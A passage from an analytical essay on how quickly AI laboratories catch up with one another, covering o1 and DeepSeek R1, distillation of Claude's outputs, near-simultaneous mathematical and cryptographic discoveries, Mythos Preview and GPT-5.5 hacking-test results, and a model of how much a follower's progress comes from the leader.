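They matter much less if OpenAI had built GPT-4 and held it back. Google was already reacting to ChatGPT by March 2023, so GPT-4's release can hardly have delayed it by another six months. If OpenAI would have kept GPT-4 back until a rival caught up, a year is a reasonable minimum for how much earlier the public got a model this good. With the extra six-month delay that the forecasters considered, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in September 2023, six months later than it did, and would probably still have been first by about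 five months.

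## OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and distillation

GPT-4 kept its lead for about a year, but a rival claimed to have matched part of OpenAI's next major advance within ten weeks. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. It was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The text it writes along the way is its chain of thought, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

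The case is a good test of imitation because OpenAI revealed that the approach worked but hid most of how it worked.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high school mathematicians, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, solved 12%. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Two graphs showed o1's score rising smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem.

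The post did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how OpenAI rewarded the model. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. But it published a few examples from o1-preview, so rivals could see what successful reasoning looked like.

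Followers came quickly:

| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | 84 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

DeepSeek advertised its November preview as matching o1-preview on two mathematics tests. R1 is the more important follower, because DeepSeek released the model's parameters and explained how it had trained them. The scores each company reported show how close it came:

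| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH: school and competition mathematics | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

R1 had caught up with the full o1 in mathematics, but not quite with o1-preview in science. The lag in mathematics is 46 days counting from the full o1's release. But OpenAI had published that model's scores in September, so it must have had some version of the model by then. Counting from September gives 130 days, which is a better measure of how far behind DeepSeek was.

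### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) along with the model and later revised the paper for the journal Nature. The company first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained only to predict text.

In each step of training, R1-Zero generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. A program checked the final answers by comparing mathematical results with the known answers and running code against tests. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in the right place, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

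DeepSeek then compared each solution with the others for the same problem. If solution i earned reward r_i, its advantage was

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct, and correct solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct solutions and less likely to write the wrong ones, but limits how much it can change at once. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

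After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions had become much longer, and it had started checking its work and trying alternatives, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to do so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages:

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME score afterwards |
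|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, after people and another DeepSeek model had made them more readable | 59.0% |
| 2 | Applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| 3 | Trained on about 600,000 correct solutions from the stage 2 model and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing | 78.1% |
| 4 | Applied reinforcement learning again, now also rewarding helpful and harmless answers | 79.8% |

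The four stages mainly made R1 more pleasant to use. Together they raised the AIME score by only two points over R1-Zero's. (The January version of the paper gave R1-Zero 71%, which would make the gain almost nine points.) So even if DeepSeek had included some of OpenAI's outputs in these stages, those outputs would explain little of R1's ability in mathematics.

### Knowing that it works

A follower can get three things from a leader: the knowledge that an approach works, the method, and the model's outputs. With o1, OpenAI revealed that its approach worked but kept the method secret, and it let people see the model's answers but not its full reasoning.

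On 27 December 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and that it is extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. He had an interest in saying so, since other companies were copying OpenAI.

But DeepSeek's own failures give his view some support. It first tried two small models, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and mostly repeated themselves as their answers got longer. It also tried grading each step of the reasoning, and a search method inspired by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but had trouble making either work at scale. Reinforcement learning worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A laboratory that did not know whether the approach could work would have had good reason to give up before then.

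The timing also fits. The 32-billion-parameter model was apparently Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which came out a week after o1-preview. If so, DeepSeek ran at least some of its successful experiments after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked.

DeepSeek tried to show that its method did not depend on o1's outputs. It applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, too early for the model to have learned from them. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the method works without copied reasoning, but we can't tell from it whether DeepSeek would have persisted without o1's example.

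Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Moonshot concentrated on reinforcement learning with long texts and on problems that combine text and images. Neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper, so at least two teams worked out a method within about four months of o1's release.

That could mean someone else would soon have built a reasoning model even without o1, or that OpenAI's announcement prompted everyone to start work at the same time. We can't use Vermont's argument about near-simultaneous inventions to decide between these explanations, because all of these companies had seen o1. Records of what they were training before 12 September would be much better evidence than their release dates.

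### The method

Several ingredients of the method were public before o1. STaR, introduced in 2022, repeatedly trains a model on its own chains of thought that lead to correct answers. Other researchers had tried rewarding each correct step. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published its way of comparing solutions within a group. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, which also used reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, came out within a week of o1-preview, too soon for o1 to have influenced it much.

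All of this counts as independent progress. But nobody had publicly combined the ingredients into a model like o1, and DeepSeek's failed experiments show that it wasn't obvious which of them to use.

DeepSeek published its method for R1, and researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released a small-scale version of R1-Zero on 25 January, five days after R1 came out. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that they used a model with seven billion parameters and only 8,000 mathematics problems. Their model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. Five days is so short that they had probably started before R1's release, in which case DeepSeek's paper may have saved them little time.

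By May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) could compare a series of attempts to reproduce R1. Starting from its own seven-billion-parameter base model, Xiaomi had reached 56.4% on AIME, which is impressive for such a small model but well short of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Other developers could easily copy DeepSeek's method but not its scale. The AI researcher Huan Sun said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 might have inspired almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models up to that point.

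### The outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to write the same answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation can be much more efficient than reinforcement learning because it trains the student on complete worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and the only feedback is whether its answer was right.

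When DeepSeek tried both approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0% on AIME, while training on R1's outputs brought it to 72.6%. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with a smaller model. Distilling from QwQ and then applying reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 8.7 points on average. Only 2.6 of those points came from the reinforcement learning after distillation, so distillation alone beat reinforcement learning alone by about six points.

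The teacher models in these experiments showed their full reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so distilling from o1 was probably less effective. However, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that o1's step-by-step answers could be enough to help train a rival. After January 2025, a follower could also learn from R1, whose reasoning anyone could read.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1's outputs?

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Nolan pointed out that this would be hard to prove without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

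DeepSeek told the Nature paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. In the paper, the company wrote that it had trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not added such text on purpose.

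These statements are compatible. A developer that collects text from the web in 2024 will pick up a lot of chatbot output, even unintentionally. DeepSeek released the base model in December 2024, three months after o1-preview, so most of that output probably came from older models that did not reason at length. The older output may still have helped, since worked solutions of any kind give reinforcement learning something to build on.

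Outsiders can't fully check DeepSeek's account because the company did not publish its training data. The critique summarised in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects to this lack of transparency. But the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B and other teams' results with R1-Zero's method make it unlikely that R1's ability came mainly from o1's outputs. DeepSeek probably benefited more from knowing that o1 existed.

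### Anthropic's counts

The evidence of distillation is stronger for later models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese companies that it said had used fake accounts to collect Claude's outputs on a large scale. By September, when the company published Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it had identified campaigns by seven. Its counts are in exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's response:

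| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | named without a new count |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

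The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in the third stage of R1's training, so a shortage of examples can't have held Alibaba back.

However, the counts don't show how much each company gained. Many exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic also found that companies used Claude to grade their own models' answers, write training problems and help develop their research tools. This help can speed up a follower too, but it isn't distillation in the strict sense. Because the September counts all come from 2026, they can't show whether DeepSeek copied o1 in 2024.

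Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February 2026, as Lawfare noted, and US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. But by the end of September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

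All sides have interests in this dispute. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that observers wrongly take fast Chinese progress as a sign that the restrictions have failed. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and who called distillation a standard technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as well. Large-scale copying very likely happened, given the detail Anthropic has published, but only Anthropic can check the exact counts.

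### How many months does distillation save?

Anthropic writes that distillation lets a company acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time" it would otherwise need, but does not estimate the fraction. In a letter to American lawmakers, it warned that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner, but did not say by how many months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall. The Brookings Institution, cited by Just Security, suggests only that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to the frontier with much less computing power.

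DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B gives a rough estimate of how much time distillation saved. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0% on AIME, slightly above o1-preview, and distillation brought it to 72.6%, slightly below the full o1. OpenAI released those two models 12 weeks apart, which suggests that distillation saved about three months. But OpenAI published both models' scores on the same day, and measured by publication date, distillation saved almost nothing. DeepSeek's much larger base model reached 77.9% through reinforcement learning, so a company that could afford to train a model that large would have gained little from distillation on this test.

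Comparing companies that distil with one that doesn't would be more informative. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might be one that doesn't. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance was not one of the companies Anthropic named. If its models took four months longer than Alibaba's to reach the same level, distillation might explain some of the gap. But differences in chips, staff and priorities might also explain it, and ByteDance could still learn from published papers.

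### Why distillation makes short lags misleading

When a follower distils, the catch-up lag largely measures how long copying takes. Suppose a follower would need 12 months to match a new model without distillation. With distillation, it spends one month collecting outputs and two months on training and release, so L is three months and s is nine. If it later cuts the whole process to two months, L falls to two and s rises to ten. The lag is then a third shorter, even though the follower is no better at developing models by itself.

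Competitors can start copying a new model almost immediately. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting Claude's outputs, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to it. A follower that works this way will stay close behind the leader as long as the leader keeps releasing models and the follower has access to them. Its short lag is weak evidence of how fast it would progress if the releases stopped or it lost access.

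Uneven abilities may be a sign that a follower relied on distillation, because a distilled model learns best the kinds of task for which its developer collected the original model's answers. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse in hacking and mathematics than on popular benchmarks. But tuning a model to popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so uneven abilities are weak evidence of distillation.

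Distillation also can't easily make a follower's model better than its teacher. Training teaches the student to write what the teacher would have written, including its mistakes, so a student that learned this perfectly would only match the teacher. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 all scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME, from 72.6% for the largest Qwen model down to 28.9% for the smallest. Part of the gap is due to these models being much smaller than R1.

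A developer can get around this limit by collecting several solutions to each problem and keeping only those that pass a check. Even if the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the student then learns only from correct solutions and may end up better than the teacher. The developer can also combine several teachers with different strengths, or apply reinforcement learning to the student. The Chinese company Skywork applied reinforcement learning to a small model distilled from R1 and raised its AIME score from 55.5% to 69.8%.

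But most of Skywork's improvement came from its own training, and the result was still ten points below R1. DeepSeek concluded that going further may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, both expensive steps that distillation lets a follower avoid. A follower that clearly overtakes the leader has therefore probably done a lot of the work itself, while one that is always three months behind may have done very little.

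## Matches made without access to the leader's system or method, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek had four months to learn from o1's announcement before it released R1. In four later cases, one laboratory matched another before it could have learned much from the other's result. These cases come closest to showing independent progress, although the laboratories still had a lot in common.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

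3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that in the hardest cases each extra variable multiplies the time needed by at least some fixed factor, whatever the method.

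On 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced that the hypothesis is false. One of its models had found a faster algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a less important factor, the algorithm solves a problem with n variables in at most about

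2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

Anthropic published its own refutation within about a day of OpenAI's. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. OpenAI published its proof ten days later, so the published proof can't have been the source. Anthropic's result passes Vermont's test of independence unless the company had heard about OpenAI's proof some other way.

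We have only Anthropic's word for the discovery date, and the company had a reason to prefer an early one. It did publish quickly, with a proof that the checking software Lean had verified, but speed alone is weak evidence that the work was independent. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs as follow-ups to the companies' papers. Researchers who could read a finished proof needed about two days to produce another, so a lag of a day or two could come from either copying or independent work, and telling them apart depends on the discovery date.

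It is also unclear which company's model found the proof first. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that both companies trace the discovery to 16 October. However, Anthropic gives that date only for its own model, and the file name of OpenAI's manuscript contains the date 25 October. If OpenAI's model found the proof on 25 October, Anthropic was nine days ahead. But that may only be the date OpenAI finished the manuscript, so its model could have found the proof before Claude did.

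### Did OpenAI's earlier release prompt the attempt?

Claude found the algorithm without human input, but people presumably chose which problems to give it. OpenAI may have influenced that choice when it released manuscripts on 6 October solving 372 open problems, including the unique games conjecture, one of the best-known questions in theoretical computer science. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, the field had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

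Anthropic had time to react. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, one model would write 14 million tokens in

14,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 39 hours.

Anthropic could therefore have read OpenAI's results, chosen a famous problem that was not among them and had the core of an answer ten days later. It also had a reputation to defend. On 21 October, Fortnow still thought Claude was "maybe not as good at proving theorems" as OpenAI's unreleased model (*Reading Messy Proofs*, Computational Complexity, 2026), although Anthropic's internal model had already found its algorithm by then.

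On the other hand, Anthropic hardly needed a rival to point out the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since hundreds of papers depend on it and anyone testing a strong model on theoretical computer science would have considered it. The most useful evidence would be the date Anthropic first gave Claude the problem, but the company's account doesn't include it.

The October release plausibly prompted the attempt, but it can't have given Anthropic the ability to succeed, because ten days is far too short to plan and train a new frontier model. If Anthropic would otherwise have tried the problem in mid-January, the follower speed-up would be three months for the refutation and zero for building a model capable of finding it.

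Anthropic may also have heard rumours of OpenAI's results. OpenAI consulted outside experts about how to release them, so some people outside the company knew before 26 October. Even a hint that the hypothesis was false would have helped, because a researcher could then stop trying to prove it and look only for a faster algorithm. There is no evidence that such a hint reached Anthropic by 16 October.

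A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it is to settle these questions from dates. OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge, working on related problems, published preprints at around the same time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI denied Buckmaster's account of how the company's work began. OpenAI said it had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If a laboratory can go from choosing a problem to solving it in under four days, even a very late hint can produce an apparent tie.

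OpenAI and Anthropic also shared much of what their models needed. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including a 2024 proof by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that connects the difficulty of problems like these to the mathematics of tensors, and OpenAI could read the same literature. Both companies use Nvidia's chips, although Anthropic also relies on chips from Google and Amazon. Claude's proof may not have drawn on OpenAI's, but Claude's development depended a good deal on OpenAI, because former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which now builds reasoning models of the kind OpenAI introduced with o1.

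How much OpenAI accelerated the refutation therefore depends on the alternative considered. If OpenAI had withheld only the paper of 26 October, Anthropic would probably have published within days or weeks. If it had also withheld the release of 6 October, the wait might have been months. If OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic might not have existed either, and so might not have found the second proof.

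### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) announced the second pair of discoveries in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. According to the statement, researchers at the two companies had "separately found" mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". They are withholding their methods and the exact times of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate the lag between the two.

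The companies' statement does not specify whether both found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would be strong evidence that their models had reached a similar level, but if each found a different one, one company might still be far from matching the other. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the discoveries as independent but attributes this to the companies' statement, so it is not separate evidence.

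No attack had been published for either company to copy. But both reported their findings to the US government and have worked closely with it since. If officials heard from the first company and then asked the second to check an algorithm, they could have guided its search without revealing the method. This is only a possibility, but the companies would need to publish more about the order of events to rule it out.

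A more ordinary explanation is that both companies were looking for flaws in the same algorithms. Before release, they test how well their models can break cryptography, and the most widely used algorithms are natural targets. Claude had earlier found mistakes in the code that runs cryptographic algorithms, and Anthropic then reported publicly that Claude could also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. Anyone who read this knew that the search could work. Both companies could also draw on decades of published research on breaking cryptography, and they had the same overlap in chips and former staff as in the 3-SAT case.

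If the discoveries were the same and independent, removing either company would have delayed them by a few months at most. The companies similarly argue that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They have an interest in that argument because it makes their own work look less consequential. As with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture, it also doesn't show what would have happened if neither had looked.

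### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best high school mathematicians six problems over two days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had an unreleased model attempt that year's problems under the contestants' time limits. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July. The Olympiad's official graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's answers.

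The two days between the announcements reflect how quickly each company graded and publicised its result, not a catch-up lag. Google DeepMind's model had already written its answers when OpenAI announced its score, so the announcement can't have influenced them.

Still, the tie doesn't show that the laboratories reached this level at the same time. The Olympiad takes place once a year, and old problems make a poor test because their solutions may be in a model's training data. If one laboratory had reached gold-medal level in September 2024 and the other only in June 2025, both would have first shown it in July 2025, and the results would have hidden the nine-month lag.

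The identical scores are also less remarkable than they seem, because the sixth problem was much harder than the others. Models of quite different ability could solve the first five, fail the sixth, and score 35.

The companies had been working toward the same goal for at least a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points at that year's Olympiad, one point short of gold, so OpenAI knew how close its rival was. Both also knew from o1 and R1 that reinforcement learning could make language models much better at mathematics. Researchers had moved between the companies, as Geoffrey Irving did in 2019. Shared hardware was a smaller factor than in the other cases, since Google trains its models on chips it designs and OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's.

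So the Olympiad is good evidence that neither laboratory needed the other's 2025 model, but weak evidence about how long either would have taken without the other's earlier work.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The lag is more precise for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. OpenAI could read Anthropic's description of the model but couldn't buy access to it and train on its answers.

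AISI tested Mythos Preview on the same 32-step attack on a simulated network that it later gave to DeepSeek V4. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was the second:

| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Success rate on the hardest separate hacking tasks | 69% | 71% |

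These differences are too small to show that either model is better, so GPT-5.5 was the first rival to match Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, 16 days after the announcement.

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days before it was announced. If OpenAI had GPT-5.5 for w_B days before releasing it, the lag in capability was

16 + 42 − w_B = 58 − w_B days.

OpenAI was therefore at most about two months behind on these tests. If it had the finished model more than 16 days before release, which is likely given how long safety testing usually takes, GPT-5.5 also passes Vermont's test with respect to the announcement.

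However, AISI's evidence suggests that the public first got this level of hacking ability from OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public almost seven weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on 9 June.

### Why seven months ahead of trend became 16 days

In its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI used a different method and judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. That is more than three times the longest capability lag consistent with AISI's results. Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear.

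One reason is that Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the older trend, while the lag is measured against OpenAI's model. If OpenAI and Anthropic both moved ahead of the trend in spring 2026, their models could each be seven months early by Epoch AI's measure but only weeks apart. Larger training runs, or more reinforcement learning on programming tasks, could have put both companies ahead. They used similar published methods and some of the same chips, trained models on similar software and competed for the same programming customers.

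Estimates that treat a model's distance above the trend as the leader's contribution can overstate how much the leader sped up progress. Cottier used this approach when he judged that GPT-3 came 11 months early. Applied to Mythos Preview, it would credit Anthropic with speeding up progress by seven months. But if OpenAI finished GPT-5.5 without Anthropic's help, the capability would have arrived at most two months later without Mythos Preview.

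The tests also measure somewhat different skills. Exploiting a flaw means turning a mistake in a program into a working attack. Attacking the simulated network requires that too, but a model must also find its way from one computer to the next and keep track of a long plan. AISI's network was small and weakly defended, so any lead that Mythos Preview had on harder targets may not have shown up in the results. Anthropic could have been two months or less ahead at attacking this network and further ahead at writing difficult exploits, in which case the seven months could be closer to the right figure for exploit writing.

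Rivals could have learned from the announcement that a general-purpose model could become this good at hacking and that large organisations and governments would take an interest, but the announcement alone did not explain how to build such a model. OpenAI might have changed its safeguards, publicity or even release date in 16 days, but it could not have planned and trained GPT-5.5 in that time. Any larger effect would appear in later models.

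Other followers, such as Chinese laboratories, could gain more from the same announcement. They have plenty of time to act on what they learned, since scaling01 expected them to need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview. But their lag is a poor measure of how much Anthropic accelerated the capability, because OpenAI was much closer to matching it.

### Coincidences get noticed

A list of near-simultaneous matches will make rivals look closer than they are. People notice when two laboratories reach the same result in the same week, but there is no lag to report for a result that only one laboratory has reached.

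OpenAI's release of 6 October shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a rival works on all 372 of the problems that OpenAI solved, without seeing OpenAI's answers. After OpenAI solves a problem, the rival has the same chance of solving it each day, and takes M months on average. The share it solves within half a month is

1 − e^(−0.5/M).

| Rival's average lag | Share matched within half a month | Expected number of near ties |
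|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0% | 30 |
| 12 months | 4.1% | 15 |
| 24 months | 2.1% | 8 |

Even a rival two years behind on average would produce about eight near ties, or about two if it worked on only a quarter of the problems. One pair of refutations within days of each other is therefore compatible with a long average lag, although it shows that Anthropic's model could solve at least one problem of this difficulty.

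Publication makes the bias worse. Once OpenAI had published its proof of the unique games conjecture, nobody could show that a later discovery was independent, and few people would have had a reason to try. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September, and the company released it 13 days later. If its model found the proof around that date, any rival that needed another month would have been too late to produce an independent match. Independent matches tend to have short lags simply because leaders don't keep most results secret for long.

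On 30 November, the same week as the joint cryptography statement, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo and colleagues reported that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. There was no joint statement about this attack. OpenAI may have needed a year to find it, or may never have tried, but a list of catch-up lags would not show either possibility.

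A complete record of attempts would be much more informative. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700. If Anthropic had tested its model on the same list before 6 October, comparing the two models' successes and failures would show how close the companies were in mathematics. AISI's hacking tests come closer to such a record, because AISI gives the same tasks to many models and records their failures too. The 16-day lag between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is therefore better evidence of how close two rivals were than the near tie over the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

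## Estimating how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader

OpenAI had only 16 days to learn from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview before it released GPT-5.5. Most followers have months, and their progress comes partly from their own work and partly from what they learn from the leader. The follower speed-up, s, depends on how much comes from each.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a simple model for working them out. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long a country that paused AI development would stay ahead of a rival that didn't. Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower. The follower's speed is

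a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, methods and tools from the leader. A follower that is far behind has a lot to learn this way, and one that is nearly level has little.

If the follower is keeping pace, so that G stays constant, it will reach the leader's current level in

L = G / (a + δG)

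months. The lag depends only on the follower's total speed, so we need another fact to separate its own research from what it borrowed. Gan uses the time the follower would need if the leader stopped.

### If the leader stopped

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, diffusion slows down, and the follower depends more and more on its own research. Closing a small piece of the gap, dG, takes dG / (a + δG) months. Adding up these times from the full gap down to zero gives the catch-up time after a halt:

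T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

Here u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops. Dividing by the lag gives

T* / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio is 1 for a follower that borrows nothing, and it rises with u, so we can solve for u if we know L and T*.

Gan takes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. The ratio is then 2, which makes u about 3.9. Diffusion supplies u / (1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80%. To see why the follower needs twice its current lag, measure the gap in months of the leader's progress:

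| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and spends the next six on the rest.

If the follower could learn nothing more from the leader at all, it would have to cover the whole gap at speed a. That would take

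G / a = L × (1 + u) = 6 × 4.9 ≈ 29 months.

The same observed lag is therefore consistent with three different catch-up times. The follower will match the leader's current level in six months if the leader keeps going, in 12 if the leader stops but its existing work continues to spread, and in about 29 if the follower is on its own from now on. A government considering a pause needs the 12-month figure. Counterfactual acceleration, L + s, is about 29 months, because it is the time the follower would take without further help. The follower speed-up is then L × u, or about 23 months. If the leader had never existed, the follower would have needed more than 29 months, because it would also have lacked everything it had already learned from the leader.

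Cottier guessed that GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, and DeepMind's lag was seven months. By the same formula, u would be about 0.86 and the borrowed share would be 46%.

The answer is very sensitive to the lag:

| Current lag (months) | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Months to catch up if the leader stops | Months with no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.8 | 94% | 12 | 67 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 80% | 12 | 29 |
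| 8 | 1.4 | 58% | 12 | 19 |

The follower with the shortest lag would take the longest on its own because the table holds the catch-up time at 12 months. If a follower is only four months behind but would still need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, it must be getting nearly all its progress from the leader.

### Where the 12 months come from

The 12-month figure is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The post puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take "approximately a year" to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It gives no calculation, and it describes its proposals as tentative and the product of most of a week's work.

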